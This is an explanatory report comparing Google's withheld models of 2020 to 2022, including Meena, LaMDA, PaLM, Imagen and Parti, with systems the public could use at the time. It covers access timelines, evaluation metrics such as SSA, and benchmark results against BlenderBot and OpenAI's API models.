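# Google's withheld language and image models before ChatGPT, 2020 to 2022

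## What was withheld, and what could the public use at the time?

Between 2020 and 2022 Google trained several language and image models and described them in papers and blog posts, but did not let the general public use them. The best known are the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, the language model PaLM, and the image generators Imagen and Parti. Anthropic, a smaller AI company, had an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 and kept it back too. All six were withheld models, meaning trained models that their developers used or described but did not let the general public use. A common claim is that the public saw only far weaker systems until OpenAI opened the chatbot ChatGPT to everyone in November 2022. Whether that is true depends on which systems one compares and who counts as the public. In 2021 a programmer with an OpenAI account could use very different systems from somebody talking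 to a phone assistant.

### Language models, chatbots and image generators

A language model is a program that continues text. Google's *LaMDA*, the blog post that introduced the chatbot of that name, describes a model that reads a sentence or a paragraph, attends to how its words relate to one another and predicts which words come next. More precisely, the model predicts one token at a time, which is a word or part of a word. It adds each token to the text and predicts again, eventually producing a sentence or an essay.

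The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine these predictions. Training sets them by comparing the model's guess with the token that really came next, shifting the numbers slightly to make that token more likely, and repeating this over an enormous body of text. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) reported that Meena had 2.6 billion parameters. PaLM, two years later, had 540 billion.

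Parameters are a rough measure of size. Another is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, give 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for PaLM and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, the language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI described in 2020. PaLM therefore took about eight times the compute of GPT-3 with only three times the parameters. The rest of the difference lies in the amount of text. A common rule of thumb for models of this type is

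$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where *C* is training compute, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. On that rule the two figures imply roughly 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 and 770 billion for PaLM. The two measures can come apart altogether. Wei and colleagues point out that Chinchilla, a model from Google's sister laboratory DeepMind, had a quarter of the parameters of the same laboratory's Gopher and used similar compute.

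The strongest chatbots in this period were language models with further training on dialogue. *LaMDA* (Cheng and Thoppilan, 2022) describes one that Google trained in two stages. Google first trained a model of up to 137 billion parameters to predict the next token on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web pages. It then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These were conversations between two people, along with human judgements of whether a given reply was safe, sensible, specific and interesting. In use, LaMDA drafts several replies, discards those with low predicted safety, and sends the remaining reply with the highest predicted quality.

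Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, makes heavier use of such judgements. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer then trains the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The ratings therefore change how the model writes, whereas Google used LaMDA's ratings mostly to choose among finished drafts and to clean the training data.

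Text-to-image models turn a written description (a prompt) into a picture. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, explain how Imagen does it. A language model that has seen only text converts the prompt into a sequence of numerical vectors. A second model starts from pure random noise and removes some of it at each step, using those vectors, until a picture of 64 by 64 pixels is left. Two further models enlarge the picture to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels a side. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt *c* and once without it, and combines the estimates:

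$$\tilde{\epsilon} = w\,\epsilon(z, c) + (1-w)\,\epsilon(z).$$

Here *z* is the noisy picture and *w* is the guidance weight. Setting *w* above 1 pushes the picture towards the prompt and away from what the model would have drawn without one. Google described Parti a month later in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022). Parti is closer to a language model, because it predicts a picture as a sequence of 1,024 image tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192.

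### Access levels

A model's access level describes who can use it. At the lowest level, only the owner's staff can. The next levels add invited testers, then paying developers, then all consumers, and finally anyone who downloads the model. Developers usually use an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that runs on its owner's computers. The last level requires open weights, which means the owner publishes the model's parameters so that anyone can run it, and can't withdraw it afterwards.

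Google widened access to LaMDA slowly. It announced LaMDA on 18 May 2021 (The Next Web, 2021), and 9to5Google noted then that it was not live in any product. A year later Pichai (2022), Google's chief executive, told the company's developer conference that LaMDA was open to "thousands of Googlers". Outsiders first got access on 25 August 2022, when Google began admitting small groups of people in the United States to an Android app, AI Test Kitchen, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022).

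Even these testers could not ask LaMDA whatever they liked. Chung (2022), in *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen*, describes three demonstrations in which users could name a place and explore it in imagination, give a goal and get a list of subtasks, or hold a conversation only about dogs. Google treated Imagen the same way that November. The Verge (2022) describes a demonstration in which users assembled a small monster from set materials and clothes but could not prompt the model freely. A model's access level is therefore incomplete information, since a tester in a narrow demonstration learns little about what the model can do outside it.

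In May 2022, Saharia and colleagues compared Imagen with what they called "the public version" of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Access to DALL-E 2 was still limited, however. OpenAI was letting in about 1,000 people a week at the time, according to a timeline it later published (OpenAI, 2022).

### Three publics, and the opening of GPT-3

The public frontier, meaning the best system that a particular group could use on a given date, was rarely the same for consumers, developers and researchers. Consumers use finished products. Developers can use an API to send their own prompts to a model and build something on it. An API may be enough for some researchers, but those who want to examine a model's internals or retrain it need the weights.

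GPT-3 shows how far the three could diverge. The paper came out in May 2020, and on 11 June OpenAI (2020) opened an API to the model as a private beta for applicants it approved. The company gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: selling access would pay for its research, few outsiders could run such large models anyway, and it could cut off misuse through an API but not once a model was on other people's machines. Approved developers also had to submit each app for review before it went live. In September OpenAI (2020) counted tens of thousands of applications for access.

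The waiting list for GPT-3 lasted until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) let developers in supported countries sign up and start at once. Developers without an early invitation waited about a year and a half after the GPT-3 paper. That is slightly longer than the fifteen months between LaMDA's announcement and its first outside testers, but once admitted, developers could send GPT-3 nearly any prompt. Researchers had worse access, because OpenAI's academic programme started with very few places and had tens of thousands of applicants, and the company did not release the model's weights.

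Consumers mostly used GPT-3 without knowing it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reports that more than 300 apps ran on it by March 2021. People also used Google's language models indirectly. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* (2022), citing CNBC, reports that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told employees in December 2022 that the company had so far used them "under the covers" of its products. Someone whose app used a large language model in 2021 benefited somewhat but could not test the model or hold an open conversation with it, so it seems fair to distinguish such indirect use from direct access.

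OpenAI also withheld models. It trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters for *GLIDE*, its December 2021 image generator, but released only a smaller one trained on filtered data (*GLIDE*, 2021). The best image generators available to outside researchers therefore lagged behind OpenAI's own, regardless of what Google withheld.

### Release lag, matching time and score gap

This report uses three measures to compare a withheld model with the public frontier. Release lag is the time from a model's announcement, or from the end of its training if known, until the general public could use it. Matching time is the time from the announcement until a public system did at least as well on the same test. The score gap is the withheld model's score minus the best public system's score on the same test at the same date.

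The score gap, matching time and release lag can give different impressions, as an invented example shows. A company announces model X in January 2021 with a score of 80 on some test, when the best chatbot open to consumers scores 50. The score gap is 30 points. In July 2021 a rival opens a chatbot that also scores 80, so the matching time is six months. The company opens X itself in January 2024, so the release lag is three years. The release lag alone would suggest that consumers were three years behind, although they had a chatbot with the same score after six months. If developers could already rent a model scoring 78 on the same test in January 2021, the score gap for them was only two points.

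If a developer releases a model unchanged, its matching time cannot exceed its release lag, because the released model is itself a public system that performs equally well. If a model is never released, as with Meena, its release lag never ends, but its matching time may still be short. Release lag therefore mostly measures a company's decision. The other two measures come closer to measuring what the public was missing, provided the test is good.

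### The dates

The first table lists the withheld models. The 2023 entries and the entire Claude row give commonly reported dates without a source.

| Model | Announced | First limited access outside the company | General access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 28 January 2020 | None known | None known | Adiwardana and Luong |
| LaMDA | 18 May 2021 | 25 August 2022, small US groups | 2023, in the chatbot Bard | The Next Web; SiliconANGLE |
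| PaLM | April 2022 | 2023, API preview | Successor model only, from 2023 | SiliconANGLE |
| Imagen | May 2022 | November 2022, constrained demonstrations | Later versions only, from 2023 | Saharia and colleagues; The Verge |
| Parti | June 2022 | None known | None known | *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* |
| Early Claude | March 2023, after training in 2022 | Late 2022, invited testers | 2023 | |

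Over the same years the public had the following systems. Rows without a source again give the commonly reported month or year.

| System | Who could use it, and from when | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant, a voice assistant | Consumers, from 2016 | |
| BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook (now Meta) | Anyone who downloaded it, from April 2020; US consumers could try a third version from August 2022 | |
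| GPT-3 | Approved developers from June 2020; any developer in a supported country from November 2021 | OpenAI; OpenAI |
| DALL-E 2 | 200 invited people in April 2022; a paid beta in July; everyone in September | OpenAI |
| Midjourney, an image generator | Consumers, from July 2022 | |
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | Anyone who downloaded it, from August 2022 | |
| ChatGPT | Consumers, from 30 November 2022 | |

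Anyone with a suitable computer could download Stable Diffusion three months after Google described Imagen. Consumers waited much longer for a general chatbot from a large company. ChatGPT came out almost three years after Google announced Meena, although people in the United States could try Meta's chatbot sooner. Researchers could download BlenderBot three months after Meena's announcement. These dates don't show how good the systems were.

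Google published the sizes, training methods and results of all five models, and a specialist could learn a good deal from the papers. In 2022, Wei and colleagues also listed results from an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters. But outsiders could not prompt these models themselves, so they depended on the tests and examples that the developers chose to publish. Because Google would not release Parti, *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* shows, step by step, how one complicated picture of a sloth standing by a van was made, with the best and worst of eight attempts at each stage. It states that many of its showpiece images came from repeatedly rewording the prompt and do not represent what a user would get from a single try.

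## How much better were Meena and LaMDA than the chatbots the public had?

Google published a comparison of Meena with four chatbots that outsiders could already use, which directly measured the gap in their scores. It never published such a comparison for LaMDA. It tested LaMDA against people and against less trained versions of the same model, so LaMDA's lead over public chatbots has to be largely inferred.

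### How Meena composed a reply

Many of the well-known chatbots of 2020 combined hand-written rules, stores of ready-made replies and software to choose between them. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked whether one large network could work without those components. Google trained Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. The team first removed messages that contained links, repeated the message they replied to or came from accounts with "bot" in the name, along with any that a text classifier flagged as offensive. Each training example paired up to seven earlier messages with the reply that the model had to predict. Training took thirty days on 2,048 processor cores and went through the same text 164 times.

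The team followed its progress by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text that it has not seen:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the person's actual reply. The lowest possible value is 1, for a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1. The best version of Meena scored 10.2, so its predictions were on average about as uncertain as an even choice among ten tokens.

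A trained model only supplies probabilities, and the developer still has to decide how to turn them into a reply. Google used a method called sample-and-rank. The model drafts 20 complete replies at random, and the program keeps the draft with the highest probability. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how adventurous the drafts are:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where *zᵢ* is the model's raw score for token *i*. A low temperature favours common words, which are safe and dull, and a high one gives rarer words such as names more of a chance. Google began with 0.88. The older method, beam search, hunts directly for the most probable reply, and with Meena it produced variations on a single evasive idea. To the question "Why do you like the ocean?" most of its ten best answers were some form of "I don't like the ocean, I love it." The random drafts included one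 about snorkelling and studying marine biology in Hawaii. Drafting 20 replies instead of one raised Meena's score by about ten points, while drafting 400 made its replies less sensible.

### The sensibleness and specificity average

Adiwardana and colleagues wanted a score that would penalise evasive answers. They had crowdworkers, who are people paid to do short tasks online, chat with Meena about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns. For each reply the workers judged whether it made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. If somebody says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other remarks, so it counts as sensible and unspecific. A reply that makes no sense automatically counts as unspecific too. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the two percentages:

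$$\text{SSA} = \frac{\%\,\text{sensible} + \%\,\text{specific}}{2}.$$

Mitsuku, a chatbot on a free website, gave 899 replies in its test. Raters found 72% of them sensible and 40% specific, so its SSA, the average of the two, was 56%.

Counting specificity makes a large difference to the ranking. The team wrote a dummy program called GenericBot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of prompts, raters called 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot from Microsoft. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with DialoGPT's 51%.

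In open conversation the results were as follows.

| Speaker | Who could use it | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Meena, full version | Google and its testers | | | 79% |
| Meena, trained model alone | Google and its testers | | | 72% |
| Mitsuku | Anyone with a browser | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | Anyone with a browser | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| DialoGPT | Anyone who downloaded it | 57% | 39% | 48% |
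| XiaoIce, a Mandarin chatbot | Anyone, through a Chinese social network | 45% | 17% | 31% |

Meena therefore scored 23 points higher than the chatbots available to consumers and 31 points higher than what researchers could download. Its score was about three quarters of the way from that of the best public chatbots to that of people.

Part of that lead came from adjustments made after training. The trained model alone scored 72%. Restricting the random drafts to the 40 most likely tokens at each step, with a slightly higher temperature, added two points. A hand-written rule against repetition added another five, because about a third of the earlier conversations had ended with Meena repeating itself. Without these additions, Meena would still have led Mitsuku and Cleverbot by 16 points, far more than the difference of about one point between repeated tests of the same Meena.

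Some of the rival chatbots were also tested at a disadvantage, as Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge. Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize, a contest for human-like chatbots, five times, but its makers told Google that the free website ran a different version. XiaoIce's makers told Google that Weibo, the social network through which testers reached the chatbot, had carried a limited version for some months. Most testers also shared one account, which confused the profile that XiaoIce builds of each user, and they had no clear way to reset it between conversations. Microsoft had not released a program for choosing DialoGPT's replies, so Google had to write its own.

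XiaoIce's 31% is even lower than GenericBot's 35%, although the two scores come from different set-ups. XiaoIce was a commercial product and GenericBot had only two replies, so it is hard to believe that XiaoIce was worse to talk to. Its designers aimed to keep people engaged over the long term, and testers noticed empathy and a fun personality, neither of which counts towards SSA.

Cleverbot gives the fairest comparison, since Google reached it through its API and tested it with the same kind of crowdworkers as Meena. It also scored 56%, but the team suspected this was too high, because greetings and goodbyes make up much of a short chat and Cleverbot handled those well. On the fixed prompts its SSA dropped to 44%, while Meena scored about the same on both tests. Meena's lead in this kind of conversation was therefore probably real and large, though its exact size depends on how Google ran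 the test.

### BlenderBot and the matching time

In April 2020, three months after Google announced Meena, Facebook released BlenderBot with open weights. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) describes three sizes, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. The middle one is based roughly on Meena's architecture, which Google had published without releasing the model. Facebook trained BlenderBot on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned it on smaller collections of conversations in which crowdworkers had played a character, responded to somebody's feelings or discussed a topic with access to Wikipedia. Facebook also required each reply to be at least 20 tokens long.

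Raters read a complete BlenderBot conversation beside a complete Meena conversation and answered two questions. They chose the middle-sized BlenderBot 75% of the time when asked "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", which measures engagingness, and 65% of the time when asked "Which speaker sounds more human?"

Since Facebook could not run Meena, it used transcripts of Meena's conversations that Google had put online. Google had removed some toxic conversations from these, which, if anything, should have helped Meena. Facebook collected 100 new conversations per model and dropped those in which a safety classifier flagged something its crowdworkers wrote. The people who talked to the two chatbots may also have differed. According to Roller and colleagues, Google employees held the Meena conversations and knew which model they were talking to, since some of the conversations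 open with "Hi Meena!". Adiwardana and colleagues instead describe crowdworkers talking to Meena, and mention employees only for Mitsuku, XiaoIce and the conversations between people. Who they were could matter, because Meena's partners wrote 8.2 tokens per turn on average, while BlenderBot's wrote 16.3. Meena may have bored its partners, as Facebook's interpretation of such figures would suggest, or their short messages may have given Meena less to respond to.

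BlenderBot's advantage over Meena depended heavily on reply length. Its replies averaged 21.3 tokens, about twice Meena's 10.4. When Facebook removed the minimum length, the same model averaged 9.5 tokens and lost its advantage. Raters then split 50–50 on engagingness and favoured Meena 54–46 on humanness. Raters clearly liked longer replies, and people also give them, averaging 18 tokens when talking to one another. The two models seem about equal in conversational skill, with BlenderBot having the better length setting for this test.

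Li, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *LEGOEval*, repeated the comparison to try out their software for running such experiments. Their raters preferred BlenderBot 72% of the time for engagingness and 68% for humanness. If each of their 114 data points was one comparison, the margin of error is about eight or nine points, so both figures agree with Facebook's. This is good evidence that other raters would judge the transcripts similarly, but it can't resolve the doubts about how people produced the Meena transcripts, because Meena itself was still unavailable.

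For anyone able to download and run BlenderBot, the matching time was about three months. The version without a minimum length would also support that figure, since a tie counts as a match. But the figure holds only for Facebook's test. Nobody could calculate a comparable SSA for BlenderBot because, as Roller and colleagues point out, Google had not released its fixed prompts or the exact wording of the question that raters answered.

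Consumers benefited much less from BlenderBot's open weights, which are of little use to anyone who can't run them. Even specialists found BlenderBot slow. In *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, Doğruöz and Skantze (2022) waited about 30 seconds for each reply from the middle-sized model on their own computer. Consumers in the United States had to wait for the third version, which came about thirty months after Meena's announcement. The comparisons with Meena all used the first version, so they don't show when consumers could first use a chatbot as good as Meena.

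### How LaMDA checked its drafts

LaMDA's largest version had about fifty times as many parameters as Meena, and Google trained it on nearly forty times as many words. Google puts the model's training compute at 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's. Half of the text was dialogue from public forums, and the rest included web pages, Wikipedia and programming sites, so LaMDA could also serve as a general language model before Google specialised it for conversation.

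Google also added a third component, interestingness, to its quality measure, for replies that were witty, insightful or likely to arouse curiosity. As chatbots improved, they could give replies that were sensible and specific but still useless, such as "You can throw a ball by first picking it up and then throwing it." Google also added a safety measure, the share of replies that broke none of a list of rules about harm and unfair bias, which it derived from its AI principles.

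Groundedness measured how often a rater could confirm a chatbot's claims about the outside world from an authoritative source. It is the percentage of replies containing such claims that a rater could confirm, while informativeness is the number of confirmed replies as a percentage of all replies. If a chatbot gives 100 replies, 60 of which make factual claims, and raters can confirm 45, its groundedness is 75% and its informativeness 45%. A chatbot that makes only a few safe claims could therefore score well on groundedness but would score poorly on informativeness.

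To improve these scores, Google had crowdworkers hold 6,400 conversations with LaMDA for quality and 8,000 for safety, and others rated the replies. Google then turned each rating into a line of text consisting of the conversation, the reply, the name of a property such as "sensible", and a 1 or a 0. By fine-tuning on such lines, LaMDA learned to predict the final digit just as it predicted any other token. The same model could therefore write replies and classify them. The system discards drafts whose predicted safety falls below a threshold and ranks the rest by

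$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

Suppose one draft has probabilities of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.10, and another has 0.85, 0.80 and 0.40. The first scores 3.25 and the second 3.75, so LaMDA sends the second, although it is a little more likely to be nonsense. Google also used the classifiers to pick out 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in the original training text, and fine-tuned LaMDA to write like those.

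For factual questions, LaMDA could use a calculator, a translator and a search system. To teach it to use these tools, Google trained it on conversations in which crowdworkers had looked up the model's claims and corrected its replies. LaMDA first wrote a draft, then a second line that began with a marker, which sent the line either to the tools as a query or to the user as the finished reply. After a query, the system added the result to the text and LaMDA wrote another line, up to a fixed limit of queries.

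In an example from Google, a researcher asked LaMDA about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA's draft reply claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, which is implausible, since he was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. LaMDA then searched for "Miró and Gascoigne" twice. The first result described an artist who had found her calling late in life, and the second mentioned that she had practised ikebana, Japanese flower arrangement, before turning to sculpture. Neither supported the claim about Miró, and the final reply left him out, mentioned the flower arranging instead and linked to the source.

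### LaMDA's scores

Google's results compare the largest model before fine-tuning with finished versions of LaMDA at two sizes:

| Measure | 137 billion parameters, before fine-tuning | LaMDA, 2 billion | LaMDA, 137 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 80.2% | 81.8% | 92.3% |
| Specificity | 49.8% | 74.8% | 79.0% |
| Interestingness | 15.8% | 23.4% | 25.7% |
| Safety | 88.0% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
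| Groundedness | 57.9% | 53.0% | 73.2% |
| Informativeness | 41.3% | 41.8% | 62.3% |

The smallest fine-tuned LaMDA model beat the largest model that had not been fine-tuned on everything except groundedness, though only narrowly on sensibleness and informativeness. Google trained the small model from scratch in a day and a half on 64 chips and fine-tuned it in three hours on 16, while the largest model took almost 58 days to train on 1,024 chips. A good part of LaMDA's conversational quality therefore came from fine-tuning on a few thousand rated conversations, which much smaller developers could have done, but its factual grounding depended more on model size.

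Google also had crowdworkers write replies to the same test conversations, with search tools available, and had other workers rate the replies. The largest LaMDA scored close to the crowdworkers on several measures and higher on interestingness. Google warns that this may be a weak standard, because the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write anything fascinating. LaMDA scored well below them on safety and groundedness. It was more informative than people answering from memory, but far less so than people who could look things up.

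A groundedness of 73.2% means that raters could not trace roughly one in four of LaMDA's factual replies to a known source. In one of Google's sample conversations, a user asks when the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon. LaMDA correctly answers that he never did, but a few turns later it describes him bringing back rock samples from the moon. In the deliberately provocative conversations used for the safety score, about one reply in twenty broke a rule. That rate might be tolerable in a research project, but it would produce many violations in a product with millions of users.

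Google's tables for LaMDA don't include any public chatbots, but they allow a rough comparison because Google measured LaMDA's quality on the same 1,477 fixed prompts it had used for Meena. LaMDA's scores for sensibleness and specificity average about 86%. In the earlier Meena tests on those prompts, people scored 82%, Meena with its improved drafting 74%, DialoGPT 51% and Cleverbot 44%. The raters were different, so gaps of a few points, including LaMDA's apparent lead over people, mean little. LaMDA's 35-point lead over DialoGPT is too large to dismiss for that reason.

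By then, though, DialoGPT was no longer the right comparison, because researchers had BlenderBot and developers had GPT-3. The closest stand-in for GPT-3 in Google's results is the 137-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning, which took about the same training compute and averages 65% on sensibleness and specificity. This suggests that unmodified GPT-3 would have scored about 20 points below LaMDA, but that is a guess, since Google did not test GPT-3. GPT-3 had probably seen less dialogue in training, which would widen the gap, but developers could improve its replies with well-chosen prompts or by ranking several drafts, which would narrow it. Without a direct comparison, it isn't possible to say firmly when a publicly available model matched LaMDA either.

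### Small talk and useful answers

Google designed the measures for both chatbots, hired the raters and chose which transcripts to publish. This is normal in research, but other researchers can usually run their own tests on a system, and they couldn't with Meena or LaMDA. Anyone who suspected that SSA favored Meena could check only the conversations Google had released.

Doğruöz and Skantze took the first 50 published conversations between Meena and a person, and two annotators sorted them using a list of 39 kinds of everyday conversation, including gossip, complaints, making plans and asking a favour. Both annotators put 44 of the 50 under small talk. They did the same with 49 of 50 conversations between two people, so Meena was not the reason people avoided harder subjects. Strangers who have to chat about anything for a few minutes make small talk. Google's claim that Meena could talk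 about virtually anything therefore rested on conversations in which hardly anybody had tried to go beyond small talk.

Since they could not get Meena, Doğruöz and Skantze tried other kinds of conversation on BlenderBot. One tester held 16 conversations with it, each of a different type, and the same 16 with another person. Five judges then compared each pair. They favoured the human in nearly every type, usually by a wide margin, with attempts at persuasion the main exception. In Facebook's own test, raters had preferred BlenderBot to a person 49% of the time. The study is a small pilot, but the difference between the two results suggests that the short, aimless chats in Facebook's test made BlenderBot look far better than it was. Roller and colleagues had themselves found it easy to goad the model into factual errors, which rarely came up in the test conversations because these stayed shallow.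 Meena may well have had the same weakness, since its tests had the same format.

SSA also didn't measure whether a chatbot was useful. Adiwardana and colleagues note that their fixed prompts included no simple arithmetic and no factual questions such as how fast a cheetah runs. Readers in 2020 couldn't tell from Meena's 79% whether it could help them with a letter or a piece of code.

Google came somewhat closer to testing usefulness with LaMDA. It had the model recommend music and answer questions about Mount Everest as if it were the mountain, and asked crowdworkers which replies were both correct and helpful. They chose 65% of the Everest replies and 57% of the music replies, compared with 18% and 31% for the same model without fine-tuning. The extra training had therefore made LaMDA much more useful, at least in these roles. But about 30% of its Everest replies stated facts that raters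 could not trace to a source, and about 7% of its music recommendations came with a broken link.

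## How much better was PaLM than the language models open to developers?

PaLM, which Google announced on 4 April 2022, far outperformed the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had described two years earlier. But by then developers could use newer models. OpenAI had added two to its API about three weeks before the announcement, and one of them did about as well as PaLM when Google's own researchers gave all three models the same reasoning problems.

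### PaLM's size and headline results

Google trained the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on 6,144 chips, six times as many as it used for LaMDA. In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) say the training text consisted of web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and code. About 22% was in languages other than English and 5% was code. Slator's *Google Pathways Language Model* gives the total as 780 billion tokens, which is consistent with the 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP reported for PaLM's training. PaLM's training compute was about eight times GPT-3's and seven times LaMDA's.

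Google tried PaLM on 29 widely used English tests of question answering, sentence completion, reading comprehension and common sense. Google gave the model no extra training for them, only a prompt with at most a few solved examples, which researchers call few-shot prompting. PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of the 29. On 58 tasks from BIG-bench, a newer and more varied collection, it scored higher than the average person who attempted them. It could also explain jokes that did not appear on the web.

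On GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren, PaLM solved 58%. Children aged nine to twelve solve about 60% on average. The previous record of 55% had taken much more work. Researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3 on 7,500 such problems and given it a calculator and a second model to check its solutions, while PaLM needed only eight solved examples in its prompt.

These results show that PaLM was better than the models Google compared it with, but they provide little evidence of what developers were missing. Narang and Chowdhery name six earlier models that were compared with PaLM on the 29 tests: GPT-3, Google's GLaM and LaMDA, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia. Only GPT-3, the oldest of the six, was generally open to developers.

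### What OpenAI's API offered in April 2022

Any developer in a supported country had been able to sign up for OpenAI's API since November 2021. "Tens of thousands" of developers were already using GPT-3 in March 2021, according to VentureBeat. On 15 March 2022 OpenAI introduced new versions of GPT-3 and of Codex, its series of models for writing programs. The new versions were called text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 and cost the same as the previous ones. The announcement was mainly about a new way to edit text and insert passages into it, so a reader could easily have missed that the models had improved.

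Any developer with an account could use text-davinci-002. OpenAI listed Codex as a limited beta, so access to code-davinci-002 was probably narrower. Both models were in regular use in 2022, since OpenAI reported that a configuration error on 6 September had overloaded them and caused customers' requests to fail.

It was also hard to tell what OpenAI's models were from their names. OpenAI later explained that code-davinci-002 was a general base model trained on both text and code, and that text-davinci-002 was a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. It grouped both under the name GPT-3.5, which it had not used publicly when it released them. Google's researchers therefore had to guess. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) list text-davinci-002 as "GPT-3 175B" and say that it "presumably" corresponds to a model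 of that size. Anyone who thought their tables compared PaLM with the GPT-3 of 2020 would have underestimated how much OpenAI had changed its model.

### Google's like-for-like comparison

Wei and colleagues were testing chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved problems with the working written out step by step. The model then tends to write out its own working before it answers, and can use each step to predict the next. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt showed only a question and its answer. When the prompt included the working for a similar problem about tennis balls, the model subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and answered 9.

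The researchers wrote eight such examples and used them for four of their five sets of arithmetic problems. For the fifth, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems called AQuA, they used four different examples. They also wrote prompts for five sets of commonsense problems. Every model received the same prompts and always generated the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the scores. The percentages of correct answers with chain-of-thought prompting were as follows.

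| Test | LaMDA | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 14.3 | 46.9 | 63.1 | 56.9 |
| SVAMP, word problems with varied wording | 37.5 | 68.9 | 76.4 | 79.0 |
| ASDiv, assorted word problems | 46.6 | 71.3 | 80.4 | 73.9 |
| AQuA, algebra | 20.6 | 35.8 | 45.3 | 35.8 |
| MAWPS, mostly easier word problems | 57.9 | 87.1 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| CSQA, everyday knowledge | 57.9 | 73.5 | 77.9 | 79.9 |
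| StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 65.4 | 65.4 | 73.2 | 77.8 |
| Working out dates | 26.8 | 52.1 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 85.8 | 82.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| SayCan, turning requests into robot actions | 46.6 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 91.7 |

PaLM led code-davinci-002 on two of the arithmetic sets, by 2.6 and 0.7 points, and trailed it on the other three by 6 to 10 points. On commonsense problems it led on four sets out of five, by at most five points. The simple averages over all ten sets were about 76% for code-davinci-002, 75% for PaLM, 67% for text-davinci-002 and 46% for LaMDA. PaLM and the best model in OpenAI's API were roughly equal on this kind of problem.

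Developers who could use only text-davinci-002 were further behind. PaLM beat it on nine sets and tied on AQuA, leading by ten points on GSM8K and about thirteen on dates. This lead was much smaller than PaLM's lead over the original GPT-3. LaMDA was strong in conversation but far weaker at arithmetic than either of OpenAI's models. It scored 20.6% on AQuA, about what guessing among five choices would give.

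Chance or the choice of prompt could explain some of the differences. SayCan has only 120 problems, so PaLM's lead there comes to four answers. To see how much the wording of the examples mattered, Wei and colleagues had two more members of the team write the working for the same eight problems, and also tried a more concise version and examples from GSM8K itself. Across these versions, LaMDA's score on GSM8K ranged from 11.1% to 17.6%. They tried different orders of the examples mainly on LaMDA, because running PaLM and OpenAI's models was expensive, but SayCan was small enough to repeat on PaLM. The paper also gives two figures for PaLM on StrategyQA, 75.6% in the text and 77.8% in its table of results, but PaLM leads with either.

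The choice of prompt reverses one result, on CSQA, where code-davinci-002 scored 82.3% when its prompt contained only questions and answers, better than PaLM with either kind of prompt. A developer who used whichever kind of prompt worked best on each set would have had a better model than PaLM on five of the ten.

Wei and colleagues all worked at Google Research, so their comparison is unlikely to be biased in OpenAI's favour. They published the inputs and outputs for LaMDA and OpenAI's text models. Outsiders could repeat the tests on OpenAI's models through the API, but nobody outside Google could repeat them on PaLM. If the researchers unconsciously preferred prompts that suited their own models, PaLM would have looked better than it was.

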